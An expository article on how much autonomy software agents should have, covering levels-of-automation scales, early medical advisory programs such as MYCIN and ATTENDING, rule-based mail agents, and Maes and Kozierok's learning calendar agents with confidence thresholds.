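# Whether software agents should recommend or decide for the people they serve

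## What it means for software to recommend or to decide

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, with some freedom over how or when. It may sort mail, keep a calendar, buy things or write code. Whoever builds one or gives it a job has to decide how much it may do alone. It can lay out options, ask permission for a step, or take the step itself. Engineers working on underwater robots drew up a ten-point scale for this range of choices in 1978, and designers of language-model agents still use scales derived from it.

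A meeting invitation is enough to show the range. A supplier writes to a manager and asks for an hour on Thursday afternoon. The manager has an agent that can see the calendar and read and send mail. The agent could:

- list the free hours on Thursday and leave the manager to write back;
- propose one reply, accepting three o'clock, which the manager may use or ignore;
- propose that reply and send it once the manager says yes;
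- announce that the reply will go out in ten minutes, and send it unless the manager objects;
- send the reply and tell the manager afterwards.

The supplier may end up reading the same words in every case, but the outcomes differ if the manager is on a plane and does nothing. An agent that lists times, proposes a reply or waits for approval then sends nothing. An agent that sends unless vetoed, or sends and reports, still answers the supplier, though the answer may be wrong.

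### Principals, delegation and error

In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) defined an agent as "someone who acts on your behalf" and loosely compared their programs to travel agents and insurance agents. The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is the principal, here the manager. Delegation means handing over a task and some room to judge how to do it. The instruction determines how much room the agent has. "Accept Thursday at three" leaves almost none, while "Find a time with the supplier this month" lets the agent choose the day, the hour, the length and perhaps which other meeting to move.

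Etzioni and Weld used driving to describe how much latitude an agent might have, since people then called the internet the Information Superhighway. An agent could be a backseat driver, who makes constant suggestions, a taxi driver, who takes the passenger to an address and leaves, or a concierge, who makes the trip unnecessary. The qualities they wanted in an agent included being able to ask clarifying questions, change a request or even refuse one, rather than obey blindly.

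An agent recommends when it presents one or more options and leaves both the choice and the action to the principal. It decides when it chooses an action and carries it out without asking the principal first. An approval step falls between the two, because the agent must get a person's yes before it acts. If a manager approves a reply and the agent sends it, the manager has made the choice. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* draws the same boundary, counting a decision as automated only when the algorithm determines the final choice, not when it helps with the choice or implements it.

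The agent gives the manager a ten-minute warning but doesn't ask for approval, and the reply goes out if the manager says nothing. On these definitions the agent has decided, although the manager has a chance to stop the reply.

A delegated error is a mistake made by whoever was given a task that harms the principal or others. Suppose the agent accepts a three o'clock meeting with a supplier, but the manager had promised to be at a school play then, and nobody had entered it in the calendar. The manager must now miss the play or break the appointment, and if the manager goes to the play, the supplier may cross town for nothing. A human secretary using the same calendar could have made the same mistake, and that would also be a delegated error.

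### Ten levels of automation

The 1978 scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. They thought fully autonomous machines were not yet feasible for such work, and intermediate levels of automation offered some of the benefit. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they also wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

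The wording of the levels here follows Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, who reproduce the 1978 version.

| Level | Division of work | The meeting invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement | The manager picks a time and writes the reply; the mail program sends it |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The agent lists Thursday's free hours |
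| 3 | The computer helps determine the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The agent lists the free hours and marks three o'clock as the best |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not do | The agent proposes one reply; the manager sends it or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and implements it if the person approves | The agent sends the reply after a yes |
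| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The agent sends the reply unless the manager vetoes it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did | The agent sends the reply and reports |
| 8 | As at level 7, but the computer tells the person only if asked | The agent sends the reply; the manager learns of it by asking |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what the person should be told | The agent sends the reply and chooses what to mention |
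| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | The agent judges whether the supplier deserves an answer, and may keep quiet either way |

The software moves from asking to deciding between levels 5 and 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the software reports its actions. This difference matters because a manager who hears on Tuesday about a bad Thursday appointment can still cancel it.

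Most later writers use the condensed version that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made standard. It keeps the same numbering but changes what some levels mean. At level 3, the computer suggests one option in the 1978 version but narrows the choice to a few in the 2000 version. At level 6, the 1978 version gives the person "plenty of time" to stop the action, while the 2000 version allows only a restricted time to veto it. Readers therefore need to know which version a writer is using to interpret a claim that an agent works "at level 3".

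The condensed version also dropped the breakdown of each level into human and computer functions. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) notes that the original table ran to three pages and set the two kinds of function side by side, with arrows from one to the other. The functions were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party. At level 5, the agent gets the options, selects the reply, waits for the manager to approve it, and then starts. At level 4, it stops after selecting. Johnson and colleagues object that the list mixes different kinds of activity, since getting options is work on the task, while approving and telling are communication between the parties.

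They also recall the original title, which limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Answering an invitation takes several such steps. An agent that waits for a yes before it replies has already decided, without asking, which messages count as invitations and which calendar entries count as busy. Johnson and colleagues extend the point, arguing that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A level therefore applies to a single step, and rating a whole agent with one number leaves out most of what it does.

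Sheridan seems to have agreed that people relied too heavily on the scale. Johnson and colleagues quote him as saying that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers the complaint that the levels gave designers no guidance by noting that the 1978 report was never meant to give any. Tsamados and colleagues still consider this a serious weakness, because designers must find the right level for each setting on their own.

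### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this by dividing a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

1. Gathering information. The agent reads the supplier's message, the calendar and perhaps earlier mail.
2. Analysing it. The agent works out that three o'clock is free and that the supplier's last two meetings overran.
3. Selecting a decision. The agent settles on accepting three o'clock.
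4. Carrying it out. The agent sends the reply and blocks the hour.

An assistant that recommends often has heavy automation in the first two stages and none in the last. The reverse is just as easy to build. A manager can read the mail and pick the hour, then leave the agent to write to everyone involved, find a room and send reminders. Both arrangements are loosely half automated, but an assistant that recommends can mislead the manager about the facts, while an agent that carries out the manager's decision can bungle a sound instruction.

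Gathering information can be automated to different degrees. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of automation in judges' work, grades the automation of each stage from low to full. At the low grade of gathering, the computer collects and displays information and offers filters. At the next grade, it also highlights what is relevant. At the high grade, it filters and ranks what the person sees. At the full grade, it filters and ranks without showing the person anything. The person might still formally make the final decision, but without seeing the information behind it.

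### Why the line blurs

Suppose the manager is free on Thursday at two, three and five. The agent lists only two and three, because the manager rarely takes calls after four, and the manager picks three. The scale puts this at level 2, nearly the bottom, even though the agent alone ruled out five o'clock. Johnson and colleagues argue that if whoever fetches the options can filter them, and the receiver has no other way of knowing what they were, it is unclear whether fetching is the lower level, or who holds the power.

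The condition that the person has no other way of knowing matters a great deal. A manager who can open the calendar and see the gap at five has lost little, but one whose agent moved the supplier's message to a folder nobody reads has lost the whole decision, and the supplier has in effect been refused.

Ranking is milder, since every option stays in view, but it still influences the choice. Many people will take the top entry, particularly if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. A single drafted reply influences people more, because they can accept it with one tap but have to write a message if they disagree.

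An agent can leave out options and still be recommending rather than deciding. Some filtering is unavoidable, since a list of every free quarter-hour until next summer would help no one, and a good secretary leaves things out too. But the principal needs some idea of what the agent omitted and why, and a way to ask for the rest.

The distinction between recommending and deciding also blurs when a person keeps control over an agent that decides. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" because they put human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale. He treats them as two separate dimensions and aims for a high degree of both. For example, an agent might accept supplier meetings without asking, but only on days the manager has chosen and never before ten, with a visible log and a button to withdraw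 the reply. This agent decides, by the definition above, but the manager may have more control than one who approves forty drafts a day without reading them.

### From levels of machine to roles of user

Recent scales for language-model agents tend to describe what is left for the person to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles for the user. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs permission for specified risky actions. An observer can only watch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, adopts these five roles and traces the idea of graded levels back through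 the four stages to the undersea report.

Approval sits halfway up the 1978 scale but near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale because they grade a whole task. Their approver's agent takes most steps without waiting for approval, which is level 6 or above on the 1978 scale, and seeks approval for a few, which is level 5. The term "consultant" also changes meaning between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the five user roles beside an earlier scale that describes the agent's role. In the earlier scale, the AI is the consultant and does substantive work only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

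Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, clearly defined job. Johnson and colleagues had earlier drawn a similar distinction between self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. An agent that could handle a manager's entire diary may still have to ask before changing an appointment.

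### What the choice turns on

Whether the agent should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much asking would burden the person.

An agent can be more likely to make a mistake about one part of a message than another. If a supplier asks to meet a manager at three o'clock, the manager's agent can easily check that the time is free, but it is hard for the agent to know whether the manager wants to see the supplier at all, because the calendar does not show that. Some agents estimate their own certainty and act only when it is above a confidence threshold, a minimum that someone has set in advance.

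The harm a mistake does depends on what it displaces and who bears it. A scheduling clash with a court date is more serious than one with a weekly catch-up. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for expert, high-stakes work, where an inaccurate action can be especially harmful and the user's absence can raise questions about who is accountable.

Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from what it costs. The manager can withdraw an acceptance with an apology. But if the agent declines and tells the supplier that the manager has a hospital appointment, the manager can't take that information back. An agent might reasonably send an acceptance without asking, but still need the manager's approval before giving anyone a reason.

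Asking takes the manager's time and attention, and the supplier may give the hour to someone else while the question waits. Suppose one reply in fifty is wrong, each wrong reply takes twenty minutes to repair, and asking takes the manager twenty seconds. Over fifty replies, asking takes about seventeen minutes and saves twenty, provided the manager spots the bad reply. If the manager catches only half of the bad replies, asking saves just ten minutes on average, and the manager would do better to let the agent send replies without approval. If a wrong reply loses a whole day instead of twenty minutes, asking still saves time even when the manager misses half of them.

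All four vary from one message to the next, so the same agent can sensibly accept a routine catch-up meeting by itself, ask before replying to a supplier, and only list the options when an invitation clashes with something the manager has already promised.

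## Machines that advised and the first ideas of delegation, 1960 to 1992

When Sheridan and Verplank drew up their levels of automation in 1978, researchers had been arguing for almost two decades about what people should leave to a computer. Two essays from 1960 set out much of the argument. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped for a close partnership between people and computers. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He feared that people would be too slow to correct the machines they had started.

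### Partnership and its limits

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept track of how he spent the hours he regarded as work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked for information, plotted graphs and told an assistant how to plot more. Once he spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that he had studied only himself, but he concluded that machines could do most of this work better than people.

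In the partnership Licklider imagined, people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would test the hypotheses, run simulations and draw the graphs. It might also suggest a course of action, as the American air-defence system SAGE already did. People would handle very unlikely situations, which are individually rare but together often too probable to neglect. The computer would therefore sometimes recommend, and the person would decide, but Licklider did not offer this as a permanent rule. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, and thought the partnership might last anywhere from ten to five hundred years.

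Licklider complained that computers answered too late: a commander who took a problem to a programmer would get a printout the following week, long after the battle. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had the opposite worry, that a machine would finish acting before anyone understood what it was doing. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. An operator who has an off switch but no information about when to use it is in the same state. Wiener wrote that an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

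That owner also asked for the wrong thing. Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that they have given it the purpose they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly stated purpose does less harm when someone can notice the mistake and stop the machine in time. The manager's ten-minute chance to veto a reply is of little use if the manager can't tell that the reply is wrong.

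In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some tasks from computers, however capable computers became. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements back into questions, and he was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automatic therapy. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life. He therefore believed that judging in court and treating the mentally ill should be left to people.

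Unlike Licklider's boundary, Weizenbaum's does not move as machines improve, because a more accurate program would still lack the standing to choose. But his boundary is hard to apply because many tasks require both calculation and judgment. A doctor picking an antibiotic calculates which organisms are likely and judges which risks the patient should run.

### Why medical programs gave advice

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program to help doctors choose antibiotics. Its opening screen, reproduced in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, introduced it as a program to advise the doctor on treating an infection. The researchers had found that physicians often made mistakes in choosing these drugs. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, they modelled MYCIN's sessions on the way doctors already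 consulted each other so that doctors would be comfortable with the program. When a doctor consults a specialist in this way, the specialist gives an opinion and the doctor still writes the prescription.

Incomplete medical knowledge was another reason for caution. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, contrasted diagnosing a patient with finding a fault in a car. Every part of a car has a known function, but doctors seldom understand a disease fully. They draw on past cases, published studies and the patient's circumstances as well as on what they know about causes. A program that has only some of this knowledge can still help a doctor who has the rest.

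MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism stained gram-positive, was round and grew in clumps, the program took this as evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism was *Staphylococcus*. MYCIN worked backwards from a question, such as the organism's identity, to the rules that could answer it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. The doctor could type WHY or HOW to see the reasoning.

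### How MYCIN compared with physicians

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on meningitis, at the stage when doctors must choose drugs before they know the cause. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student read the same summaries the researchers gave MYCIN and prescribed treatment. They had no time limit and could consult any textbook. The researchers added MYCIN's prescription and the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

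Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all hundred prescriptions. They did not know who had written which, or that a computer had written any. They accepted a prescription if it matched their own or seemed a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most graders accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
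|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
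| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty specialist by two ratings out of 80, which means little with ten cases. The differences across all ten prescribers were statistically significant, and it is fair to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the Stanford specialists and much better than the student.

The graders often disagreed with each other, so even 65 per cent is a better result than it looks. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin, as had four of the graders. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Avoiding undertreatment could also lead to overtreatment. The doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been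 enough.

Yu and colleagues measured the quality of MYCIN's advice. No doctor in the study used the program to treat anyone, so the scores can't show whether doctors would prescribe better with it than without it. The researchers left MYCIN's effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications for later work. They had meant from the start to try it on hospital wards, but they never did.

### Why good advice was not enough

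*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, explains why the program never entered routine use. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a session could take thirty minutes or an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, money for extending the program was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to move on to new designs. They stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

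A program that only advises takes up its user's time on every case, including the many where the user would have chosen well alone. The Stanford group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, to reduce that time. ONCOCIN entered limited use in a cancer clinic in May 1981 and helped doctors follow experimental chemotherapy plans. The doctor spent five to seven minutes filling in an on-screen copy of a form the clinic already required, while the program worked out a treatment. The doctor could then accept or change the recommendation.

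### Programs that commented on the doctor's own plan

Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale, reversed the order of the consultation with his program ATTENDING. An anaesthetist first entered a plan, and the program then discussed its risks and the alternatives, an approach researchers call critiquing. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) objected that programs that simulate a doctor's decisions end up trying to tell the doctor how to practise. He argued that critiquing had social, medical and medicolegal advantages.

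ATTENDING represented the possible anaesthetic plans as a network. Each link stood for a technique or drug and listed its risks, and a complete plan was a path through the network. The program traced the doctor's plan through the network, searched for nearby paths with lower risk, refined the comparison with rules about the particular patient, and wrote the result in English paragraphs.

Rennels and Miller give the example of a man with severe asthma who may also have lost blood volume. The doctor proposes to start the anaesthetic with thiopental. The program critiques this plan because thiopental could tighten the airways and lower the blood pressure. It suggests ketamine, which tends to widen the airways and support blood pressure. The doctor then decides on the final plan.

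The doctor has to think before seeing the program's critique, which makes it harder to accept an answer uncritically. The program also does not have to name one best treatment, so critiquing suits fields like anaesthesia where competent doctors differ. But it can only judge a plan against goals, and the doctor may have different ones. A later version for patients on ventilators stated its goals before discussing the settings. In one case its first goal was to raise a patient's dangerously low oxygen, and it suggested trying pure oxygen before the higher air pressure the doctor had proposed, because that pressure could worsen swelling in the skull. Rennels and Miller asked what such a program should do when the doctor disagrees about the goals themselves, and thought it might critique those too.

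The advantages of critiquing remained largely unproven. Miller's group was using ATTENDING experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists in 1983, and five years later Rennels and Miller still described it as a research prototype.

### The soft robot and the butler

Other researchers wanted to delegate work to computers. In a 1984 article in *Scientific American*, the computer scientist Alan Kay traced the idea of a software agent to John McCarthy in the mid-1950s and the name to Oliver Selfridge a few years later, when both were at MIT. They had imagined a program that would take a goal, carry out the computer operations needed to reach it, and ask a person for advice when it got stuck. Kay called it a "soft robot" that lived and worked inside the computer's world.

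Unlike MYCIN, which gave advice to doctors, the soft robot would ask its principal for advice, and only when it was stuck. This saves the principal much attention, but it works only if the program can tell that something is wrong. The machine running Wiener's bottle factory would never have asked for advice, because it was meeting its target every day.

Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded the MIT Media Lab, compared the ideal computer to a well-trained English butler. In *Less Is More*, a section of his 1995 book *Being Digital*, the butler answers the phone, recognises callers, judges when to interrupt and may tell a white lie for the employer. Negroponte also wrote that if a secretary falls ill, it would not help for the agency to send Albert Einstein, because the job depends more on knowing the employer than on intelligence.

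This describes a great deal of freedom, since a white lie commits the employer to a story the employer may never have heard. Negroponte's working examples were also human. He praised his own "intelligent pager", which delivered only timely and relevant messages, and explained that only one person had its number and screened every message.

Apple had already shown such an assistant in the film *Knowledge Navigator* (1987), in which a professor talks to a man in a bow tie on the screen of a folding computer. The figure reads out messages and appointments, finds papers for a lecture, calls a colleague and answers the phone when the professor's mother rings. Actors played the scene and no such program existed, so the film could not show what would happen when the assistant misunderstood. Erickson, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, later used the bow-tied figure to distinguish two meanings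 of "agent": a program that acts with some independence and a program that looks like a person. A calendar that lets colleagues book free slots under the owner's rules, for example, can do a secretary's scheduling without looking like a person.

### Agents whose rules the user could read

Thomas Malone and colleagues at MIT built agents of this plainer kind. Their Information Lens, a mail system from 1987, let people write rules for sorting their messages. Senders filled in templates with fields such as the deadline for a request or the time of a meeting, so the program could act on those fields without understanding the rest of the text. A rule might move any request due today into an urgent folder, delete certain announcements or forward some messages to a colleague.

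Crowston and Malone (1988), in *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work*, described "semiautonomous" agents. Once a user had set one up, it processed messages on its own, but the user could always inspect and change its rules, and it could pass hard cases back. A calendar agent might book appointments by itself for people or times the user had chosen beforehand, and refer every other request to the user.

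Malone and colleagues later summed up the approach as "glass boxes, not black boxes". Erickson agreed with the aim but doubted it would always work, because some programs rank documents by statistics too complex to explain usefully to users. Rules suit routine messages, whose contents people can predict.

Even a simple rule can have consequences that its author misses. Crowston and Malone describe a program that bargains for a buyer. If the seller asks a price *x* and the buyer's limit *y* is lower, the program offers 2*y* − *x*. With a limit of £100 and an asking price of £120, it offers £80. But a seller who knows the rule can average the two prices to find the secret limit of £100, then hold out for it. Crowston and Malone therefore expected principals to keep such rules extremely secret and perhaps add some randomness. The principal should still be able to see the rules, as long as the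 other side cannot.

They also thought that people should do some communicating themselves. A dean's secretary may ring a professor to ask for names of reviewers for a tenure case, but should not ring to announce the result. They thought anyone dealing with an agent should be able to appeal to its principal. Otherwise, a bank manager could blame a refused loan on the computer, even though people at the bank had set the policy.

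Crowston and Malone borrowed the word "principal" from economics, where agency theory studies people who depend on others to act for them. An employer does not know everything an employee knows and can't be sure the employee will act in the employer's interest, so the employer pays for monitoring and incentives. They argued that computers have no interests of their own, so a principal can match a program's values to the principal's own more precisely than a person's, and may spend less on supervising it. They added that a perfect match would cost money and might not be worth it.

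A mail-sorting program won't shirk or take bribes, so the principal doesn't need to give it incentives. The principal may still need to monitor it, because a program with no interests of its own will follow even a badly written rule every time. It may also serve someone else's interests. Crowston and Malone warned that an agent can become a means of controlling the user when the principal is a company rather than the user, and they wanted the user to be the principal in most cases.

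## Agents that learned when to suggest and when to act, 1993 to 1997

Malone's mail rules helped only people who were willing to write them. A user had to notice that a rule would be useful, express it in the system's terms and rewrite it when work habits changed. An expert could instead program an agent in advance with knowledge about its users, but this took a great deal of work and the agent could not adapt to any one person. At the MIT Media Lab, Pattie Maes led research on software agents. In 1993, she and her colleague there, Kozierok, proposed in *Learning Interface Agents* that an agent should learn by observing its user at work.

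Maes and Kozierok meant these agents to complement direct manipulation, the style of interface in which the user acts on visible objects and sees the result at once. Direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and monitor every event, and they thought this would not work for the growing number of untrained people using computers for mail and news.

An agent that started out knowing little would also give its user time to learn how it behaved. Maes and Kozierok thought it unwise to give anyone a highly autonomous agent from the start, and cited Shneiderman's argument that users would feel they had lost control. The user of a learning agent could read its suggestions for weeks and delegate more as the suggestions improved. This approach suited repetitive tasks that people did in different ways. If everyone answered invitations the same way, an expert could program the answer once.

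### How the agents learned

Maes and Kozierok built a mail agent that learned to file and flag messages, and a calendar agent that learned to answer meeting invitations. Both worked in four steps:

1. Each time the user did something, the agent stored the situation together with the action. The mail agent recorded the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had read or answered the message. The calendar agent recorded thirty-two details about the meeting, any meetings it clashed with, and the user's schedule for that day and week.
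2. When a message or invitation arrived, the agent measured its distance from each stored case. It compared the two feature by feature and added up the differences, giving more weight to features that had gone closely with the user's actions in the past. Two senders counted as similar if the user had usually treated their messages alike.
3. The agent took the few closest cases, five in the tests, and scored each action that occurred among them according to how close those cases were. It predicted the action with the highest score.
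4. The agent calculated a confidence level for the prediction.

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, describe the calculation in the fourth step:

confidence = [1 − (d_pred / n_pred) / (d_other / n_other)] × n_total / N

Suppose a supplier asks a manager for an hour on Thursday. The agent finds the five most similar past invitations. The manager accepted three and declined one, and the fifth is too different to count, so the agent predicts that the manager will accept.

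| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of closest cases the agent considers | 5 |
| d_pred | Distance to the closest case with the predicted action | 0.2 |
| n_pred | Number of those N cases that lie within a set maximum distance and have the predicted action | 3 |
| d_other | Distance to the closest case with a different action | 0.6 |
| n_other | Number of those N cases that lie within the maximum distance and have a different action, counted as at least 1 | 1 |
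| n_total | n_pred + n_other | 4 |

(Both papers define n_other as the "minimum of 1" and the count, but they must mean at least 1, because the formula divides by it.)

Dividing 0.2 by 3 gives about 0.07, and dividing 0.6 by 1 gives 0.6. The ratio of the first result to the second is about 0.11, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.89 for the part in square brackets. Multiplying by four fifths gives a confidence of about 0.71. If the result is negative, the agent sets its confidence to zero. A negative result usually occurs when the closest cases point to several different actions.

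The part in square brackets measures how clearly the past cases favour one action. The last part lowers the confidence when the agent has few similar cases, which keeps a new agent from reaching high confidence after a single acceptance. But the formula gives credit for any similar case, whatever the user did in it. If the fifth case had been close enough to count and the manager had accepted that invitation too, the confidence would be 0.92. If the manager had declined it, the confidence would be 0.78, which is still higher than 0.71, even though a second refusal gives the agent little reason to accept the supplier's invitation without asking.

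### The tell-me and do-it thresholds

The user of Maes and Kozierok's agent set two thresholds for its confidence in a prediction, a "tell-me" threshold and a higher "do-it" threshold. When its confidence was between the two, the agent offered the prediction as a suggestion. Above the do-it threshold, it took the action without asking for approval. Below the tell-me threshold, it showed the prediction only if the user asked.

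With a tell-me threshold of 0.3 and a do-it threshold of 0.8, the agent would suggest accepting the supplier's invitation, and the manager would decide. If the manager lowered the do-it threshold to 0.7, the agent would accept the invitation by itself.

Each type of action had its own thresholds, so the user could set a higher do-it threshold for actions that were harder to undo. A manager might let the agent file messages at 0.7 but require 0.95 before it declined an invitation. Kozierok and Maes also suggested letting the agent act alone only when the meeting was at least a certain time away. The agent recorded everything it did by itself but reported it only when the user asked, so a manager who never asked might not learn of a meeting until the supplier arrived. Reporting only on request is level 8 on the 1978 scale.

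A confidence of 0.71 measures how well the new case fits the old ones, not the chance that the agent is right, so the user needs to know how often predictions at that level have been right. Kozierok and Maes planned to give users a graph of the agent's past predictions, with right and wrong ones marked and their confidence on the vertical axis, so that users could set the do-it threshold above most of the mistakes. The formula also leaves out how serious a mistake would be. Users had to allow for that when choosing the thresholds, whereas later researchers calculated them from the expected benefits and harms of acting.

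### Correcting the agent

The agent could explain a prediction by showing the user similar past situations and what the user had done in them. This partly answers Erickson's worry that some programs use statistics too complex to explain. A manager could see that the agent had confused a supplier's sales pitch with a contract review, even without seeing how it had weighted thirty-two features.

When the calendar agent made a wrong prediction, it asked the user whether it had misjudged the importance of the person who called the meeting, the other participants or the topic. It kept a rating for each of these, starting at neutral. If the user accepted an invitation the agent had expected them to decline, and gave the organiser's importance as a reason, the agent raised the organiser's rating slightly. A user could also inspect the report of automated actions and tell the agent not to repeat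 one. Users could teach the mail agent by example, making up a message from a particular sender and dragging it into a folder.

Kozierok and Maes treated a suggestion the user accepted in the same way as an action the user chose alone. This is a weakness if people are prone to automation bias. When a manager accepts a mediocre suggestion because it is only one click away, the agent counts the choice as another example of what the manager prefers. The agent's own earlier advice can then raise its confidence towards the do-it threshold.

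### The test with seven calendar agents

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agents on several months' worth of invented meetings. They made up a research group of a professor, the professor's director and six students, and gave each person a timetable and preferred meeting times, mostly modelled on real people. They then wrote meeting requests and chose replies that fit each person's characteristics. The agents predicted these replies, and the researchers plotted the results for seven agents, leaving out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random.

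All seven agents eventually made mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. An agent that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, because it can then withhold its suggestion or prompt the user for a decision. The agents also twice worked together to find a time for the whole group. Everyone could attend both times, though the second was less convenient for two people. A manual check found no better slot.

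Maes and Kozierok plotted the predictions without giving an overall error rate, and each agent made only a few dozen of them. The simulated users behaved more consistently than real people would, and the researchers expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the agents' learning. They were only beginning to test the calendar agent in their own office. They drew their example thresholds on the graph after they knew which predictions were right. A fairer test would fix the thresholds first and then count the mistakes the agent made when acting on its own. The results show that the confidence level could separate good predictions from bad ones when users behaved consistently, but not that a real manager could safely let the agent answer invitations.

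The group's later mail agent, Maxims, worked with Eudora, a mail program for Macintoshes and PCs. According to the 1995 MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, once Maxims had learned the user's habits, it showed its recommended action for each message in an extra column.

### Smaller predictions at Carnegie Mellon

Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University were building a calendar apprentice at the same time. It also learned from its user, but their experiments concentrated on predicting details such as a meeting's location, length and day of the week. The user still decides whether to have the meeting at all. A wrong guess about the room also does little harm if the user sees it before the invitation goes out.

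The apprentice ran two learning methods in competition, a decision tree and a neural network. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions, such as who will attend and whether the meeting is a regular one. Both methods condense past cases into a general pattern, while the MIT agents kept every case. Kozierok and Maes thought that keeping the cases could give better predictions, though each prediction took more computing time. They also saw it as an advantage that their agent estimated how good each suggestion was, so that the user could decide when to let it act. They reported that the Carnegie Mellon experiments had shown that learning systems often did better than hand-coded ones, but they did not compare the two calendar agents on the same meetings.

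### Letizia and the case for only suggesting

Henry Lieberman, also at the Media Lab, thought that some agents should not act for their users at all. *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997) described Letizia, a program that looked for web pages while its user browsed. It read the pages the user chose and built a profile of the user's interests from words that were common on those pages but rare elsewhere. It then searched outwards from the current page, checking pages one link away before those two links away, and started again whenever the user moved to a new page.

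Letizia displayed its recommendations in a separate browser window, which the user could move to or ignore. In Lieberman's example, a user had been reading about France and then about jazz. If the user opened a calendar of Boston events, Letizia might find an announcement of a French jazz festival a couple of links away.

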